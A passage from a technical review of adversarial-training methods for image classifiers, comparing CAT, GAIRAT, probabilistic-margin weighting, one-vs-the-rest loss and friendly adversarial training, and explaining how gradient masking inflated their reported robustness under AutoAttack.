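Customised adversarial training (*CAT*; Cheng, Lei and colleagues, 2020) gives each image its own epsilon and its own softened label. Every image starts with an epsilon of zero. Each time an image comes up in training, PGD attacks it with an epsilon 0.005 larger than its current one. If the attack fails, the image keeps the larger epsilon, up to 8/255; otherwise its epsilon stays the same.

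The label then becomes less certain as the radius grows:

$$\tilde{y}_i = (1 - c\,\epsilon_i)\, y_i + c\,\epsilon_i\, u, \qquad c = 10$$

Here $y_i$ gives all the probability to the correct class, and $u$ is a random set of class probabilities. At the full radius, $c\,\epsilon_i$ is 0.31, so with ten classes the target probability for the correct class averages about 0.72. Cheng and colleagues argue that a network should not be fully confident about an image that an attack has moved towards the decision boundary.

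The method's results on a wide residual network looked far better than anything else at the time. Clean accuracy was 93.48% and PGD-20 accuracy was 73.38%, compared with quoted figures of 87.30% and 52.68% for standard adversarial training. However, accuracy under the C&W attack was only 61.88%. A second version, which added a term to the training loss to encourage a larger margin, reached 71.67% under C&W, 73.16% under PGD-20 and 89.61% on clean data.

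AutoAttack gave a very different result. Sitawarin and colleagues measured these accuracies in per cent:

| Dataset and network | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PRN-20 | 86.46 | 21.69 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | 89.61 | 34.78 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-34-10 | 62.84 | 16.82 |
| MNIST, epsilon 0.3 | 99.46 | 0.00 |

The clean accuracy in the second row is identical to what Cheng and colleagues report for their margin version, so this may be the same network. If so, more than half of its reported robustness was only apparent.

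Cheng and colleagues' checks for gradient masking were too weak to find it. Increasing PGD to 500 steps lowered accuracy by only about two points, but extra steps would not help if the gradient pointed the wrong way at every step. Their network also had 88.66% accuracy on adversarial examples made for an ordinary network. Standard adversarial training had 85.84% on the same test, even though direct attacks defeat it on about half the images. Accuracy also hardly fell as they increased the test epsilon, which is a known warning sign of gradient masking.

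### Is label smoothing to blame?

Sitawarin and colleagues suspect the label smoothing, but smoothing alone is not enough to cause such a failure. Pan's networks were also trained with strong smoothing, and the full AutoAttack suite found almost no adversarial examples for them that its two APGD attacks had missed. In Cheng and colleagues' tests with a VGG-16 network, combining smoothing with individual radii raised PGD accuracy much more than using either alone.

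Their formula leads to a more specific problem, which neither paper discusses. The training attack maximises the loss for the softened label, which is lowest when the network's predicted probability equals the target. If the network is already more confident than the target, the attack can raise the loss by making the network even more confident.

In the linear example, with weights (2, -1), the input (1.2, 0.4) has a margin of 2.0, so the correct class has a probability of 0.88. With two classes, the average softened target at the full radius is 0.84. Because 0.88 is above the target, the first attack step moves the input away from the decision boundary to (1.3, 0.3), where the margin is 2.3. The attack therefore counts as a failure, and the image gets a larger radius.

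This would make the training attack weak, but that alone does not explain the high accuracy under PGD at test time. The gradients around test images must also be misleading. Training towards a fixed target probability could contribute by flattening the network's output near each image, which would leave PGD little gradient to follow. Training with the softened label but attacking with the original one would help to separate these explanations.

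### How GAIRAT weights its examples

GAIRAT keeps the full PGD attack but changes how much each image counts in the weight update. In *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) argue that even large networks lack the capacity to fit all attacked images, so training should concentrate on those near the decision boundary.

They estimate an image's distance from the boundary by counting the PGD steps, $\kappa$, that it takes to cause an error. The count is 0 if the network misclassifies the clean image and $K$ if all $K$ steps fail. The weight is

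$$\omega = \frac{1 + \tanh\left(\lambda + 5\,(1 - 2\kappa/K)\right)}{2}$$

and the algorithm then rescales the weights in each batch to add up to 1. In their main experiments, $K$ is 10 and $\lambda$ is 0, and all images count equally for the first 60 of 120 epochs.

| Steps needed, $\kappa$ | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight before rescaling | 0.99995 | 0.998 | 0.881 | 0.500 | 0.119 | 0.0025 | 0.00005 |

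The formula gives almost no weight to images that resist the attack. In a batch of 100 images where one is misclassified after two steps and the other 99 resist all ten, that one image gets 99.5% of the total weight.

In the linear example with $K = 4$, the attack first succeeds on the input (0.5, 0.5) at the second step, and this input gets a weight of 0.5. The attack never succeeds on the input (1.2, 0.4), whose weight is about 11,000 times smaller. If these two inputs form a batch, (1.2, 0.4) has practically no influence on the update.

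GAIRAT appeared to be clearly better than standard training on a WRN-32-10. At the last epoch, its accuracy under PGD-20 was 53.76%, compared with 46.73% for standard training, and its clean accuracy was only about one point lower.

### Why GAIRAT looked robust

When Hitaj and colleagues multiplied GAIRAT's class scores by 10 inside the attack, GAIRAT's PGD-20 accuracy fell from 53.76% to 43.89%. The lowest accuracy for standard adversarial training was 46.73%, with unscaled scores, so GAIRAT was less robust. Under PGD+, the lowest accuracies were 43.27% for GAIRAT and 46.08% for standard adversarial training. Adding more PGD steps without scaling the scores had not revealed the problem.

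Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022), in *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*, examined the margins of attacked training images to find the cause. Standard training produced one group of images with large margins and another with margins near zero. GAIRAT produced only the group near zero. Its reweighting had lowered the margins of easy images, as one would expect when they get little weight, without raising those of difficult ones.

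Small margins make a network easier to attack, but they do not explain why PGD missed so many errors. The limit from the discussion of BETA may explain it. With ten classes, even an exact attack on cross-entropy can return a point whose margin is up to 2.20 above the lowest in the ball. This matters little if margins are large, but when they cluster near zero, the attack can easily return a correctly classified point even though the ball contains an error.

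Multiplying the scores by 10 reduces the maximum shortfall to 0.22 in the original units. This bound assumes an exact search, and PGD is only approximate, so the bound supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. Kanai and colleagues also cite earlier work that found GAIRAT's predictions unusually spread out across classes, which is when cross-entropy is most misleading as a guide for attacks.

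Zhang, Zhu and colleagues had themselves found that, on a ResNet-18, the C&W attack reduced the accuracy of both GAIRAT and standard training to about 40%, which removed GAIRAT's advantage. They attribute the drop to a mismatch between training with PGD and testing with C&W. In their conclusion, they concede that GAIRAT does not defend equally well against all attacks, and argue that no defence trained on one attack can be expected to.

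This is a weak defence of the method. The attacks search the same perturbation ball, so any error they find is one that GAIRAT was supposed to remove. Standard adversarial training also uses only PGD, yet it loses much less of its measured robustness under stronger attacks.

### AutoAttack results and later weighting schemes

Kanai and colleagues tested GAIRAT and several related methods under AutoAttack, without extra training data. Each figure is the average robust accuracy (%) of three networks. The first, third and fourth columns use a ResNet-18, and the second uses a WRN-34-10.

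| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, large network | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 48.0 | 51.9 | 45.6 | 23.7 |
| GAIRAT | 37.7 | 41.8 | 37.6 | 19.8 |
| Probabilistic margins | 39.6 | 43.3 | 41.2 | 16.7 |
| MMA | 37.2 | 43.1 | 41.0 | 18.4 |
| TRADES | 48.8 | 52.9 | 49.4 | 23.2 |
| Switching one-vs-the-rest loss | 49.4 | 53.1 | 48.5 | 24.3 |

GAIRAT is less robust than standard training in every column, by about ten points on CIFAR-10. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues report a much better AutoAttack result, 59.64%, for a WRN-28-10 with 500,000 extra images, but this network used a different loss:

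$$\ell(f_\theta(x), y) + \beta\left[\omega\, \mathrm{KL}\left(f_\theta(\tilde{x}_{\mathrm{PGD}}) \,\|\, f_\theta(x)\right) + (1-\omega)\, \mathrm{KL}\left(f_\theta(\tilde{x}_{\mathrm{CW}}) \,\|\, f_\theta(x)\right)\right]$$

The two weights inside the brackets always add up to 1, so no image loses its influence. The formula only changes how the penalty is split between PGD and C&W. An earlier method with the same extra images and no such weighting reached 59.53%. The high score therefore comes mainly from the extra data and is almost no evidence for GAIRAT's original weights.

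Probabilistic margins, which Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, replace the step count with a continuous measure:

$$w = \mathrm{sigmoid}\left(-\gamma\,(\mathrm{PM} - \beta)\right), \qquad \mathrm{PM} = p_y(\tilde{x}) - \max_{k \ne y} p_k(\tilde{x})$$

PM is P-SAT's probability gap with the sign reversed, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ set the steepness and position of the curve. PM is finer than a count of whole steps, but the method still gives easy images less weight. Its AutoAttack results are slightly better than GAIRAT's on CIFAR-10 and worse on CIFAR-100, so a finer measure of distance does not fix the problem.

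The one-vs-the-rest loss does avoid it. Kanai and colleagues leave ordinary cross-entropy on the easier images and change the loss for those with the smallest margins, which are 40% of each batch on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. The new loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{OVR}} = \log(1 + e^{-z_y}) + \sum_{k \ne y} \log(1 + e^{z_k})$$

In a simplified model where training can move the class scores freely, the margin after a long training time $t$ grows roughly like $\log t$ under cross-entropy and like $2 \log t$ under the new loss. Multiplying the cross-entropy by a weight has the same effect as training for proportionally longer, so a tenfold weight eventually adds just $\log 10$, or 2.3, to the margin. In training on CIFAR-10, the new loss gave margins 1.87 times as large as cross-entropy did, close to the predicted factor of two.

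Scaling up the scores also enlarges the margins, so larger margins alone do not prove robustness. Kanai and colleagues therefore also compared the margins with the size of the gradients, and the new loss still did better than standard training. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, its accuracy under AutoAttack is 1.4 points higher than that of standard training, and it performs about as well as TRADES overall. Applying it to every image raised the margins further but lowered robust accuracy on test images because of overfitting.

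### How an early-stopped attack differs

In the bent example above, a multi-step early-stopped attack with tau = 0 and a step size of 2 stops at a distance of 2, where the margin is -0.75. FGSM skips over this point. The usual training step of 0.007 is slightly smaller, about 1.8/255.

Fixing a small number of steps in advance does not give the same protection as stopping early. After the collapse in Pan's experiment, accuracy under a three-step PGD attack rose to 86%, although ten-step PGD could still defeat the network. An early-stopped attack with a limit of ten steps would have continued on the images that three steps failed to fool.

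Unlike customised adversarial training, friendly adversarial training uses the original label in both the attack and the weight update, so making the network more confident never counts as progress for the attack. A failed attack also has no lasting effect on the image's radius, since the next attack may again use the whole ball.

Friendly adversarial training differs most from GAIRAT on images that the model still classifies correctly after every attack step. Both methods use the number of steps before the first error, but GAIRAT gives these images almost no weight, while friendly adversarial training runs the full attack on them and weights them the same as any others. In the linear example, (1.2, 0.4) gets half the weight in a two-input batch under friendly adversarial training, compared with less than a ten-thousandth under GAIRAT, so training continues to increase its margin.

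Training close to the decision boundary can still leave a network vulnerable to attack. MMA, which trains on points where the prediction changes, has only 37.2% accuracy under AutoAttack in Kanai and colleagues' comparison. Finding an error on each image evidently does not guarantee robustness, though MMA's result does not apply directly to friendly adversarial training because the two methods differ in other ways too.

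The GAIRAT paper also contains a less favourable result for friendly adversarial training. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues retrained it on a WRN-32-10, with tau rising from 0 to 6, and tested the checkpoint with the highest PGD-20 accuracy:

| Method | Clean | PGD-20 | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 86.92 | 51.96 | 51.28 |
| Friendly adversarial training | 89.16 | 51.24 | 46.14 |

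At the best checkpoint, switching from PGD-20 to PGD+ lowers the accuracy of the friendly-trained network by 5.10 points and that of the standard one by only 0.68. The friendly-trained network is 2.24 points more accurate on clean data but 5.14 points less accurate under PGD+, a much larger loss than the 0.72 points measured with PGD-20. By the last epoch, the two methods are nearly level under both attacks.
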